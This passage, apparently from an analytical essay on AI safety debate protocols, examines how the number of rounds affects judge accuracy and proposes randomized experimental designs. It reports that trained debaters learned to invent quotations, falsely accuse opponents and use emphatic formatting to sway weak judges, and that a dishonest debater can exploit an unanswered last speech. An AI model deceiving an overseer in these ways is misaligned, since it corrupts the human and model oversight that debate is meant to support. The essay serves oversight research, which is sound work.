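A judge's growing suspicion improves accuracy only if it lowers dishonest consultants' success rate more than honest consultants'. In a hypothetical example, an honest consultant persuades the judge 95% of the time and a dishonest one 85%. The judge is then right 95% of the time with the honest consultant and 15% with the dishonest one, for an average accuracy of 55%. If longer sessions lower the persuasion rates to 88% and 70%, accuracy rises to 59%, even though honest consultants fail more than twice as often.

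The two protocols therefore have different best lengths, and a comparison at one fixed length favours the protocol that length suits. Khan and colleagues used three rounds for their main experiments so that debaters could criticise each other in the second round and defend themselves in the third, and to avoid the early endings that human judges had chosen in New York. If anything, that choice disadvantaged debate with language-model judges.

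In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained separate debaters for one-turn and two-turn debates. Judges were equally accurate at both lengths, even though debaters in the one-turn version could not respond to each other.

They also compared one-turn debate with double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers. With only one turn, the judge sees the same format in both, so the only difference is how the models were trained. Judges still did better with the models trained to debate. Evidently, some of the benefit of having an opponent can come from what a model learns to say in its opening speech, before anyone has rebutted it.

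### Rebuttals in more recent oversight debates

Training also matters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where Google DeepMind researchers trained one model both to solve mathematics problems as "Alice" and to criticise the solutions as "Bob". A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct, and each side earned more reward the more often the judge sided with it. The researchers compared Alice's solution alone with a two-speech debate (Alice, Bob) and a three-speech debate (Alice, Bob, Alice).

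To test the value of the last speech, the researchers weakened the judge further by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. They measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The correlation held up best during training with three speeches and worst when only Alice spoke. Alice's accuracy was also highest with three speeches and lowest when she spoke alone. With three speeches and the weakened judge, she was nearly as accurate as with two speeches and the normal judge.

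In preliminary experiments, adding a third speech did not improve the normal judge's performance. The researchers say the judge already performed adequately with two speeches, so there was little to fix.

Elasky and colleagues used a similar arrangement without training. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. Full debates had an opening and a rebuttal from each side, and a shorter version stopped after the openings.

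Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a score that averages performance on right and wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the whole gain came from the critic's opening. The judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. In the other two pairings, debate did no better than consultancy, with or without rebuttals.

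Elasky and colleagues used only questions with valid results in every format, so that lost answers would not distort the comparison. They excluded less than 5% of any dataset because of repeated failures, so they had little of the dropout that distorted Shu's raw figures.

The two results are compatible. Elasky and colleagues tested what a rebuttal adds to a single verdict, and they say their experiment can't measure the value of rebuttals in training. In the DeepMind experiment, rebuttals could also change what the models learned to write.

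### Extra rounds in multi-agent debate

In multi-agent debate, extra rounds can change the answers as well as a judge's opinion of them. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the oversight format. A critic argues that a chatbot's response is unsafe, a defender answers, and a judge gives the verdict. All three are copies of the same model, so the judge isn't weaker than the debaters, and it reads the same response they do.

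The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Costs are in hundredths of a US cent per case.

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |
| Cost | 1.24 | 2.87 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 4.36 | 4.66 |

Most of the improvement came from the first round. Lin and colleagues attribute the slight fall of 0.011 after three rounds to noise and accumulated errors, but they give no margin of error for that figure.

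Their number of rounds appears to be a cap rather than a fixed length. The software ends a debate when the critic and defender agree on the level of risk, or when a speech largely repeats an earlier one. It also settles obvious refusals before any debate starts.

The costs suggest that many debates ended early. Allowing a second round added 0.73 to the average cost, but allowing a fourth added only 0.23. A fourth round should cost at least as much as a second, because the models have more transcript to read. If so, fewer than a third as many debates reached round 4 as round 2.

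These figures therefore belong to the capped curve, where selection can't cause a decline either. But raising the cap from three to four affects only the debates still unresolved at three. If the fall is real, the harm to those debates must be several times larger than the change in the overall figure.

Other experiments find similarly small effects, and their best lengths differ:

- Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, varied the number of rounds on 500 mathematics problems and 500 questions about mathematical images. Accuracy fluctuated or levelled off, with a slight decline on the mathematics problems.
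- In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback for one to five rounds. Final accuracy was highest after one round, at 79.7%.
- In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discussed 50 very difficult science questions. The majority's accuracy improved mainly between rounds 1 and 4 and barely changed after that.

Morandi's debates with five fixed rounds likewise scored about the same as a vote after one.

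The slight decline that Li and colleagues saw may be chance, because with 500 questions and accuracy of about 55%, each point on the curve has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. They report that adding models helped more than adding rounds. On the mathematics problems, accuracy was 53.4% with two models and 56.6% with six, but that difference isn't much larger than the standard error either.

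A real decline can also have a mundane cause. In the cultural experiment, Llama 3 got worse in longer discussions mainly because it got stuck in loops. Length did cause the decline in that system, but that doesn't mean longer argument favours wrong answers. Li and colleagues read 100 failed debates and attributed 65 to models reinforcing each other's mistakes. In another 17, a model gave the right answer but the final choice missed it. Repetition or lost formatting can account for at most the remaining 18.

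### Gains and losses that cancel

A flat fixed-length curve may hide large effects in opposite directions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two extra rounds lower accuracy on the easy ones from 94% to 90%, because the losing side has more time to confuse the judge, and raise it on the hard ones from 60% to 66%. Overall accuracy goes from 77% to 78%, and an experimenter might decide the extra rounds weren't worth the cost. But if judges used them only on the hard questions, accuracy would be 80%, better than at either fixed length. (These figures are invented.)

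The early experiments aren't much help here, because they avoided easy questions. Khan and colleagues used only the hard part of QuALITY. Parrish and colleagues kept questions with a wrong answer that had misled hurried readers or that careful readers had rated the best distractor. In other studies, extra rounds helped with difficult science questions and not with cultural ones, but those experiments also used different models and ways of combining answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the questions.

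Comparing verdicts on the same questions with and without an extra round can reveal changes that cancel out in the average accuracy. Let g be the share of questions that the extra round changes from wrong to right, and l the share it changes from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is g − l and the share of verdicts that differ is g + l, so an experimenter who knows both can solve for g and l.

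In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that at most 6% of verdicts differed with and without rebuttals. If overall accuracy was the same in both cases, rebuttals corrected at most 3% of verdicts and spoiled at most 3%. Even these figures overstate the effect if the judge sometimes changes its verdict when it rereads the same transcript. Those tasks therefore can't have included a large group of hard questions where rebuttals helped, offset by a similar group of easy ones where they hurt.

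Published averages alone don't show how many verdicts extra rounds corrected and how many they spoiled. If GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell five points between a shorter and a longer debate, for example, the extra rounds might have spoiled 5% of verdicts and corrected none, or spoiled 20% and corrected 15%. In the second case, many questions would be worth giving more rounds, if someone could identify them in advance.

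To test whether hard questions gain more from extra rounds, an experimenter has to measure difficulty separately from the verdicts being compared. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right on every question at every length, independently each time. On questions the judge got wrong after round 1, accuracy would rise from 0% to 70% in the next round, and on those the judge got right, it would fall from 100% to 70%. Sorting questions by the first verdict would therefore make extra rounds appear to help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, even though they have no effect on either. Other judges' accuracy without any debate would be a safer measure of difficulty.

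### The last round

In a fixed-length debate, a speaker who knows which speech is last can make a claim that nobody will answer. The dishonest side has more to gain from this because an honest debater can usually make the same point earlier and defend it.

If both sides speak simultaneously in each round, neither can answer the other's last speech. That leaves the whole transcript unanswered in a one-round debate, but only a sixth of it in a six-round debate with speeches of equal length. The problem should therefore shrink as debates get longer, unless judges give too much weight to what they read last.

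There is some evidence that debaters take advantage of speaking last. With the weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment, Bob spoke last in the two-speech debates and learned to invent quotations and falsely accuse Alice of misreading the problem. In the three-speech debates, Alice spoke last and learned to use capital letters, bold type and accusations.

But Bob behaved much the same way when Alice could reply. If the lack of a reply had been the main cause of his bluffs, they should have become less common in the three-speech debates. An easily swayed judge seems at least as important a cause. With the normal judge, Bob more often complained about steps Alice had really skipped or about ambiguous wording.

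When speakers take turns, adding one speech also changes who speaks last. Bob, who attacked the solution, always spoke last in the two-speech debates, while Alice, who defended it, always had the last speech in the three-speech debates. A judge who favours the last speaker would reject too many correct solutions in the first case and accept too many wrong ones in the second. The benefit of the third speech might then depend partly on whether Alice's solutions were mostly right. A four-speech debate, with Bob last again, would help separate the effect of the number of speeches from the effect of who speaks last.

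In experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, judges did as well with one-turn debates as with two-turn debates, which suggests that unanswered claims don't always hurt judges' performance. An experimenter could hide when the debate will end, so that debaters can't save a claim for the last speech.

### Attention, judge strength and access to the source

A longer debate also gives the judge more to read. Khan and colleagues analysed the mistakes that human judges made after three-round debates and consultancies, and often found several causes for one mistake. Inattention contributed to 25% of the mistakes in debates and 11% of those in consultancies. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, so inattention contributed to a mistake in about 3% of all debates.

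Those sessions all had the same number of rounds, so they don't show whether attention gets worse with length. It is also unclear how much of the problem is due to the number of rounds and how much to the number of words. In the main experiment, each debater could write up to 150 words per round, so the two debaters could write up to 900 words over three rounds. If the same limit applied in the six-round debates, judges had to read up to 1,800. Comparing three rounds of 150 words with six rounds of 75 would keep the amount of reading constant and change only how often the debaters could respond.

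The judges in these experiments also differ in what they can check for themselves.

| Experiment | Judge | What the judge could see | Effect of more speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | The story, for up to five minutes per verdict | No significant change |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | The debate, with verified quotations | No gain after one or two rounds, and losses for weaker judges |
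| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Weakened language model | The problem and the solution | Better with a third speech |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Normal language model | The problem and the solution | No advantage from a third speech |
| Elasky and colleagues | Language models | The problem and the solution | No measurable change |

A judge's weakness doesn't by itself predict whether another speech will help. The weakened Gemini judge became more accurate with another speech, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate. This may be because the Gemini judge had the whole mathematics problem, so it could check the disputed step when Alice replied to Bob. GPT-3.5-Turbo could confirm that a quotation was genuine but had no access to the rest of the story.

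In the two pairings where debate failed to help, Elasky and colleagues found that judges with access to the problem often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Rebuttals seemed to make them check more. Among correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 31% of full debates and 16% of debates without rebuttals. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 53% and 25%. Each percentage rests on roughly 40 transcripts, so the difference for gpt-oss-20B could well be chance, and neither judge's overall performance improved.

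There is much less evidence about human judges, who matter most to many proposals for oversight. Parrish and colleagues compared one turn with two, but let judges read the story. Khan and colleagues gave their human judges three rounds, and Carro and colleagues gave theirs three turns. Because the last two experiments each tested human judges at only one length, they don't show whether people who depend entirely on the debaters would judge better or worse after a fourth or fifth round.

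## Experiments that randomize length

To find out whether human judges gain from a fourth or fifth round, an experimenter has to vary debate length independently of the judges' doubts. The experimenter can do this by randomizing the length itself, the version of a transcript that each judge reads, what happens when a judge asks to stop, or the price of another round.

### Hidden random endings

The most direct method is to draw each debate's length at random and keep it secret from the debaters and the judge. The experimenter first sorts the questions into blocks of similar difficulty, measured beforehand, for example by how often other people answer correctly without a debate. Within each block, the experimenter randomly assigns equal numbers of questions to one round, two rounds, three rounds and so on. The judge states a credence after every round. The software ends the debate without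 warning, and the judge's latest credence becomes the verdict.

To compare lengths j and k, the experimenter takes the difference in accuracy within each block and averages it over the blocks:

Σ_b (n_b / n) × [A_b(k) − A_b(j)].

Here n_b is the number of questions in block b, n is the total, and A_b(k) is accuracy among the block's k-round debates. Because questions are randomly assigned to the two lengths, this is an unbiased estimate of the change in the fixed-length curve.

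Blocks guard against long debates falling by chance mostly on hard questions, but they add little precision. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and judges are right on 94% of the easy ones and 66% of the hard ones. Sorting the questions into those two blocks cuts the variance of the comparison by only about 12%, because most of the variance comes from verdicts being right or wrong within each block. A better reason to use blocks is to see whether extra rounds improve accuracy more on hard questions than on easy ones.

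Keeping the length secret prevents debaters from saving a claim for a last speech that nobody can answer. It also changes the treatment, because debaters may hold back evidence that they would have used in an announced two-round debate. The results therefore apply to debates of unannounced length, and an experimenter who plans to announce the length in practice would need a separate test. Secrecy also fails at the maximum length, because debaters who know that no debate goes past six rounds will know that round 6 is the last.

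A constant chance of ending avoids that problem. After each round, the software ends the debate with probability h, which everyone can know in advance, so that

P(K = k) = h(1 − h)^(k−1).

With h = 1/3, debates last three rounds on average. Out of 1,000 debates, about 333 end after one round, 222 after two and 148 after three. Because the judge states a credence before each draw, the estimate for round 3 can use all 444 debates that reach it. The others ended only by chance, so the surviving-debate curve matches the fixed-length curve. Studying late rounds still takes many debates, since only about 132 of the 1,000 reach round 6.

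This method also gives judges a reason to take their interim credences seriously, which some judges in New York did not do, because any credence may turn out to be the final one. Debaters have a similar reason to be careful. Michael and colleagues recommend always giving debaters an incentive to argue as if the opponent may get another turn to refute them. With h = 1/3, there is a two-thirds chance of another round after a false claim.

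Random endings randomize a debate's length only if nothing else can end the debate. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) describes a computer simulation in which two debaters rule out false positions by argument, and each debate has a random chance of ending at any point. But a simulated debate also ends when only the true position is left, or when neither side has a valid argument to make. Its length therefore depends partly on the arguments, and a debate runs long only if neither of these things happens early. To avoid this, an experiment would have to keep the debate going and have debaters submit an empty speech when they have nothing to add. If a judge quits early, the experimenter should still ask for a verdict and count the debate under its assigned length.

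No published oversight experiment seems to have used hidden random endings. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) used a partial version of this approach in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, instructing debaters not to write conclusions because more rounds might follow.

### Running every debate to the cap

Debates between language models are cheap to prolong. An experimenter can run every one of them to the cap, record a verdict after each round, and work out afterwards where a given stopping rule would have ended it. If the rule would have stopped the debate on question q after round τ_q, its accuracy over n questions is

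(1/n) Σ Y_q(τ_q).

The same records give all four accuracy curves, and the experimenter can compare many stopping rules on identical debates.

To train their learned moderator, Hu and colleagues ran debates on 1,000 questions to the round limit and used the saved text of each round as training data. In each round the debaters saw one another's previous answers but nothing from the moderator. They also set the models to produce their most likely text rather than sample at random, so a debate that stopped at round 2 should match the first two rounds of a longer one almost word for word.

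The calculation is valid only if the first k rounds would be the same whether or not the debate was going to stop at round k. Morandi's sequential test satisfies this condition because the software applies it from outside and leaves the debaters' prompts unchanged. Human debaters may not satisfy it if they can see a stop coming. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters saw the judge's credence after each round. Suppose they also knew that the judge would stop at 90%. A debater losing at 85% would present their best remaining evidence at once, but could hold it back in a debate that always runs six rounds. The third round in the full-length record would then differ from the third round under a live stopping rule. Hiding the judge's credence from the debaters would remove most of this problem.

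Another way to test the condition is to run some short debates separately. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* reports 14-round debates among eight copies of a model, scored at round 3, and separate debates that ended at round 3. With GPT-4o-mini, the round-3 scores of the 14-round and separate debates were 92.7% and 92.0% on a set of school science questions, 90.0% and 92.0% on arithmetic, and 48.7% and 43.3% on graduate-level science. Even the last gap is probably chance, because the procedure was the same up to round 3 and the 14-round debates' round-3 score on those questions had a standard deviation of five points across repeated runs.

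In the same study, the best length also depended on the model. Between rounds 3 and 14 of the same debates, GPT-4.1's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 91.3% to 96.0%, while the newer GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on the school science questions fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. An experimenter who tries many stopping rules on one set of debates will find some that look good by luck, so the best-performing rule needs to be tested on new questions. For this reason, the researchers set the thresholds of their adaptive rules on separate questions.

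Poor record-keeping can make the method's results unreliable. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), pairs of language-model judges debated for up to three rebuttal rounds, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first verdict and the last. But the software recorded answer A when it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and repeated the previous verdict when it couldn't read a later one. It didn't count how often either happened, so the researchers warn against treating the gains as a clean measure of debate's effect.

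Suppose judges are right 80% of the time in every round, but the software can't read 20% of first-round verdicts and records them as answer A, which is right half the time. The recorded accuracy for round 1 is then 74%. If every verdict is readable in round 2, recorded accuracy rises by six points even though the judges are no more accurate. Replacing an unreadable verdict with the judge's previous one causes the opposite error in later rounds, because it hides real changes of mind.

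Even a perfect record of human judges' verdicts has a weakness. A judge who has given a verdict after round 1 may defend it in round 2, or may think harder after having to commit to an answer, and so may reach a different round-2 verdict from a judge who answers only once.

### Fresh judges for cut transcripts

To avoid this, the experimenter can take finished debates, make copies of each that end after round 1, round 2 and so on, and randomly assign these versions to new judges. Each judge reads one version and gives one verdict. No judge should see two versions of the same debate, or two debates about the same story. Michael and colleagues already allowed each participant to judge only one question per story.

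Cutting transcripts short measures the effect of reading more of the debate, with the debaters' behaviour held constant. It doesn't capture how debaters argue differently when they expect a shorter debate. If debaters in a six-round debate save their best quotation for round 4, the two-round version will look worse than a real two-round debate. Comparing cut transcripts with separately run short debates would show how much debaters adapt to the expected length.

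The most important choice in this design is the source of the transcripts. If the original judge chose when to stop, a debate that ended after round 2 has no round 3 to show. Using all the available transcripts at each length would therefore bring back the selection that the design is supposed to remove. An experimenter could use only debates that lasted at least three rounds and cut each of them after one, two and three. That comparison would be fair, but it would apply only to questions that judges had found worth three rounds. A result that applies to questions in general requires debates that all ran to the cap.

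Comments from the original judge can also give away the answer. When Khan and colleagues trained a language model on the New York University debates for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, they removed the human judge's last message because it often revealed which answer the judge was leaning towards. Earlier comments can do the same, so an experimenter should either remove all the judge's comments or start with debates in which the judge stayed silent. Keeping the judge silent may not reduce accuracy much. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters, although those debates had three rounds.

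Having several judges read the same version reduces the influence of any one judge's mistakes. The experimenter should then average their verdicts instead of taking a majority vote. In the same study, combining several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo by majority raised its accuracy in debates by four points. If the six-round versions had more judges than the two-round versions, voting could produce a gain of that size even if length had no effect.

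Some experiments with language-model judges come close to this design. Elasky and colleagues compared verdicts with and without the rebuttals, and a model with no memory of the first reading is in effect a fresh judge. Khan and colleagues may have made their shorter debates by cutting the six-round ones, but they don't say so. No published experiment seems to have had people read randomly cut oversight debates.

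### Overruling a request to stop

The methods so far take the stopping decision away from the judge. An experimenter may instead want to know whether judges stop at the right time. In that case the judge runs the debate as usual and asks to stop when ready. The software records the verdict, then draws at random. With some known probability it adds another round and asks for a new verdict, and otherwise the debate ends. Among debates where the judge asked to stop after round k, this estimates

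E[Y(k + 1) − Y(k) | K = k],

the value of one more round in exactly the debates that would not have had it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges ask to stop in 600 debates and the software continues half of them. Before the extra round, the judges are right in 252 of those 300 debates. During the round, 15 wrong verdicts become right and 6 right ones become wrong, so 261 are right at the end, a gain of three percentage points. Comparing each final verdict with the same judge's earlier one gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, while comparing the 300 continued debates with the 300 that stopped would give about 2.9 points.

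The before-and-after comparison uses only the continued debates, but stopping some debates at random gives judges a reason to take their first verdict seriously. If the software continued every debate, judges would learn that this verdict never counted and might stop thinking hard about it. The stopped debates also provide a check, because judges' accuracy on them should match, apart from chance, their accuracy on the continued debates before the extra round.

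Some of the gain could come from judges reconsidering their verdict rather than from the new speeches. In Shu's experiment, a second look alone produced most of the increase in unanimity. An experiment could therefore include a third group of judges who reconsider their verdict without reading anything new. The difference between that group and the one that gets another round would be the effect of the new arguments.

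This experiment would test the claim by Michael and colleagues that judges often stop too early. If a forced round raised the average of log₂(p), the judge's score before the length penalty, by more than the 0.05 points deducted per round, judges would have scored better on average by continuing.

The result says nothing about debates in which the judge wanted to go on. For those, ordinary sessions already contain a verdict before and after the next round, and an occasional unrequested ending would give judges a reason to take the earlier verdict seriously. Together, the two groups give the fixed-length effect of the second round:

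E[Y(2) − Y(1)] = P(K = 1) × (gain where the judge asked to stop) + P(K ≥ 2) × (gain where the judge wanted to go on).

If 20% of judges ask to stop after round 1 and would gain three points from a second round, while the other 80% would gain eight, the second round adds seven points on average. To measure the fixed-length effect of a third round, the software would also have to give a third round to some of the judges who asked to stop after round 1.

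Medical researchers call an experiment with repeated draws of this kind a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial, or SMART. For example, patients might be randomly assigned to one of two drugs, and after eight weeks, those who haven't improved might be randomly assigned to a higher dose or a different drug. The aim is to compare whole strategies, such as "start with drug A, and switch to drug B if there is no improvement". In a debate, the decision points come at the end of each round, where the options are to continue or end. The judge's credence and request to stop correspond to the patient's response, and the strategies are stopping rules, such as "stop when the judge asks, but never before round 2".

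Because each draw has a known probability that depends only on the debate so far, the experimenter can estimate the accuracy of a strategy that few debates followed from start to finish. If three 50/50 draws must all match a strategy, only one debate in eight will follow it, and inverse-probability weights let those debates represent the rest. The resulting estimate is much noisier, so it makes sense to randomize only where the right choice is in doubt.

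Judges may change their behaviour when they know the software can overrule them. If the software refuses half of all requests to stop, a judge who wants to stop after round 3 might start asking after round 2, and K would no longer be the length they would have chosen in an ordinary debate. A lower chance of refusal reduces this incentive but provides fewer extra rounds to study. An annoyed judge may also read the forced round carelessly, which would make it look less useful than it is. The experimenter should at least not charge the judge for that round. The debaters must not learn of the request, since a debater who knows the judge was ready to decide will argue differently.

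None of the oversight experiments in the earlier sections used randomized continuation. Ban and colleagues came closest, continuing 651 debates after their two models had agreed. But they continued all of those debates, which would otherwise have ended when the models agreed rather than at a judge's request.

### Randomizing the price of a round

An experimenter can also let the judge decide when to stop and randomly assign each debate a low or high price per extra round. Judges should stop sooner when rounds cost more. The price then serves as an instrument, a randomly assigned variable that affects the verdict only by changing the debate's length.

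Suppose, with invented figures, that debates average 3.2 rounds and 84% accuracy at the low price, and 2.2 rounds and 80% accuracy at the high price. The estimated effect of a round is

(84 − 80) / (3.2 − 2.2) = 4 percentage points.

Unlike a plot of accuracy against length within either group, this comparison is fair, because a random draw decided which debates had cheap rounds.

The four points are an average over particular debates and rounds. Let K_L and K_H be the lengths that the same debate would have at the low and high price. If the price affects the verdict only through length, then for each debate

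Y(K_L) − Y(K_H) = Σ_k [Y(k) − Y(k − 1)] for every k from K_H + 1 to K_L,

provided that K_L is never smaller than K_H. Averaging this over all debates gives the difference in accuracy, and averaging K_L − K_H gives the difference in length. Dividing the first average by the second yields

Σ_k w_k × E[Y(k) − Y(k − 1) | K_L ≥ k > K_H],

where w_k is P(K_L ≥ k > K_H) divided by the sum of those probabilities over all rounds. Round k therefore counts in proportion to the share of debates that have it at the low price but not at the high one.

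In the example, suppose the low price adds a second round to 40% of debates, a third to 35% and a fourth to 25%. These shares add up to the difference of one round. If the second round is worth 6 points in the debates that gain it, the third 4 points and the fourth 0.8, the weighted average is

0.40 × 6 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 4.0.

The experimenter can calculate the shares from the distribution of lengths at each price, but not the separate gain from each round, so an estimate of four points a round does not mean that a fourth round is worth having. A debate that would end after one round at either price doesn't contribute to the estimate, and one that the low price extends by three rounds counts three times. A different pair of prices would change the length of other debates and could give a different estimate even with the same judges and questions.

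The calculation requires two conditions besides random assignment. The first is exclusion, which means that the price must affect the verdict only through the number of rounds. This could easily fail in a debate. A judge who pays more for each round may read more carefully and ask sharper questions, and debaters who know that rounds are expensive may put their best evidence first.

If the high price makes judges more attentive, and this raises accuracy by two points at every length, accuracy in that group would have been 78% without the added attention, and the true effect would be 6 points a round instead of 4. In general, the error equals the price's direct effect on accuracy divided by the difference in length, so a price that barely changes length can produce an especially large error. If the price changed the average length by only half a round, the same two-point gain from attention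 would produce an error of four points a round.

Accuracy after round 1 provides a partial test of the exclusion condition, because every debate has a first round and the price can't have changed the debate's length by then. If judges at the high price are already more accurate, the condition has failed. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that it holds, since the price could still affect judges' attention in later rounds. Hiding the price from the debaters would at least keep it from changing their speeches.

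The second condition, monotonicity, is that a lower price never makes a debate shorter. Most judges will buy more rounds when rounds are cheap, but a judge facing a high price might ask one narrow question at a time to avoid wasting a round, and end up needing more rounds than if they had asked for everything at once. Suppose the low price adds a round to 60% of debates, where it is worth 3 points, and removes one from another 10%, where a round is worth 15. The estimate would be 0.6 points, well below the value of a round in either group. If a smaller share of debates reach a given round at the low price than at the high price, that suggests the low price made some debates shorter. But some may have become shorter even if no round shows this pattern, because debates that became longer can offset them in the shares.

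The New York experiment used the same point penalty per round throughout, so it can't provide this comparison. Its judges often stopped early even though the penalty was low, which suggests that points alone may be a weak instrument. Paying judges a bonus that shrinks with each round would probably change their decisions more. None of the oversight experiments in the earlier sections randomized the penalty.

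### How many debates it takes

Suppose an experimenter wants to tell 78% accuracy from 82%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With separate questions at each length, the required number of debates per length is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.78 × 0.22 + 0.82 × 0.18] / 0.04² ≈ 1,570,

or about 3,140 in all.

Judging the same questions at both lengths usually requires fewer. If g is again the share of verdicts that the longer debate corrects and l the share it spoils, the number of questions needed is about

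[1.96 √(g + l) + 0.84 √(g + l − (g − l)²)]² / (g − l)².

The answer depends heavily on how many verdicts change in both directions, even when the net gain is always four points.

| Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 290 |
| 8% | 4% | 590 |
| 18% | 14% | 1,570 |

The last row is close to the case where the two verdicts on a question are unrelated. In that case, pairing them would require as many questions as the first design had debates at each length.

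The largest condition in the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates. With 77 debates at each of two fixed lengths, the experimenter would have only about a 10% chance of detecting a four-point difference, and would need a difference of roughly 18 points for an 80% chance. If people had judged all 154 questions at both lengths and 12% of the verdicts had changed, the detectable difference would be about 8 points. The study produced 413 sessions in about seven months, and at that pace 3,140 debates would take about four years.

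Experiments with AI debaters are faster because only the judges have to be human. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments in five experiments on debate, consultancy and group decisions. Even if all 507 people had judged a debate alone, at one of two random lengths, the experiment could have reliably detected only differences in accuracy of about 12 percentage points or more, given the accuracy observed.

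Random endings and price changes need even larger samples. If debates end with probability 1/3 after each round, an experimenter who wants paired verdicts at rounds 2 and 3 from 590 debates has to start about 1,330. The price example, with 80% accuracy at one price and 84% at the other, needs about 1,450 debates at each price. If the price changed the average length by half a round instead of a whole one, the expected accuracy difference would be two points, and the experiment would need about 6,000 debates at each price.

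Language-model judges can easily supply this many verdicts. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000, but these concerned 100 pairs of claims on ten topics. Repeated judgments can measure the effect of length on those claims very precisely, but experimenters need more questions to learn how the effect varies across other topics. For the same budget, a trial with many questions and a few verdicts on each will usually be more informative about debate in general than one with hundreds of verdicts on each of a few questions.

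## Correcting for chosen length after the experiment

Randomized trials of length need many debates, so researchers may want to learn what they can from debates whose length the judge chose. They can learn much more if the judge stated a credence after every round.

Any debate that lasted at least k rounds then has a round-k verdict, and the fixed-length curve splits into two parts:

E[Y(k)] = P(K ≥ k) × E[Y(k) | K ≥ k] + P(K < k) × E[Y(k) | K < k].

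The only unknown is the last average, the accuracy that debates which stopped before round k would have had at round k. The capped curve doesn't need it. For n debates it is

(1/n) Σ Y_i(min(K_i, k)).

To apply a cap of three rounds, the researcher uses the final verdict of each debate that ended by round 3 and the round-3 verdict of each longer debate.

This calculation assumes that a cap would not have changed anyone's behaviour, so the result describes a cap that nobody knew about. It also assumes that the interim credences reflect what judges believed. Michael and colleagues point out that their scoring rule gave judges no reason to misreport them. But if a judge left the credence at 50% until the last round, the researcher has to count the earlier rounds as coin flips, which may understate how accurate early verdicts would have been.

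### Bounds on the missing verdicts

Suppose 40% of debates reach round 3, and judges are right in 70% of them at that point. Those debates contribute 0.4 × 70 = 28 percentage points to accuracy. The other 60% stopped earlier, and would have added anywhere from 0 points (if all their round-3 verdicts had been wrong) to 60 (if all had been right). Fixed-length accuracy at round 3 is therefore between 28% and 88%. Collecting more debates would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of debates that stopped early.

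Bounds on the effect of one round can be tighter, since the verdict before the stop is known. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, 700 of the 2,000 debates ended after one round, 595 of them with the right verdict. Among the 1,300 that continued, right verdicts rose from 855 to 934 in round 2, which adds about 4 points to overall accuracy. A second round for the other 700 could at worst have made all 595 right verdicts wrong and at best have corrected all 105 wrong ones. The effect of the second round on overall accuracy is therefore between −25.8 and +9.2 points, and the true figure is +5.5.

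Assumptions about the stopped debates can narrow the range further:

- If more rounds would not have lowered their accuracy, the capped curve is a lower bound. Suppose judges were right in 85% of the stopped debates when they stopped. Accuracy at round 3 is then at least 28 + 0.6 × 85 = 79%.
- If they would have done at least as well at round 3 as the debates still running, the surviving-debate curve is a lower bound, here 70%.
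- If some questions are flawed, even an ideal judge will miss some answers. With the 92.5% ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated, and flawed questions spread evenly, accuracy is at most 28 + 0.6 × 92.5 = 83.5%.

Together, these assumptions reduce the range from 60 points to less than five, but each could be wrong. A calibrated judge satisfies the first, but some weak language-model judges got worse in longer debates. The second fails when judges give up early on hopeless questions.

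### Difficulty measured before the debate

A researcher who knows how hard each question is can compare debates on equally hard questions and then average over the classes:

Σ_d P(d) × E[Y(k) | d, K = k].

Here P(d) is the share of all questions in difficulty class d. This method is called stratification. With the true types from the earlier example, it gives 72.5%, 78% and 82%, the same values as the fixed-length curve.

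Real measures of difficulty contain errors, and even a fairly good one can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose a label is right for 80% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, and its errors are random. Adjusting for it gives 82.3%, 78.0% and 74.2%. The curve should rise by 9.5 points, but it still falls by 8, compared with 13 before the adjustment. This happens because 60% of the one-round debates labelled "hard" are really about easy questions. The label would have to be right for about 93% of questions to stop the adjusted curve from falling.

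The most direct measure of a question's difficulty is how often other people find the answer without a debate. QuALITY includes this data, from five readers who had 45 seconds with the story and three or five who had unlimited time. It is less useful for the New York debates because Michael and colleagues used it to choose the questions. On each question they kept, three, four or five of the hurried readers were wrong, and none of the readers with unlimited time were.

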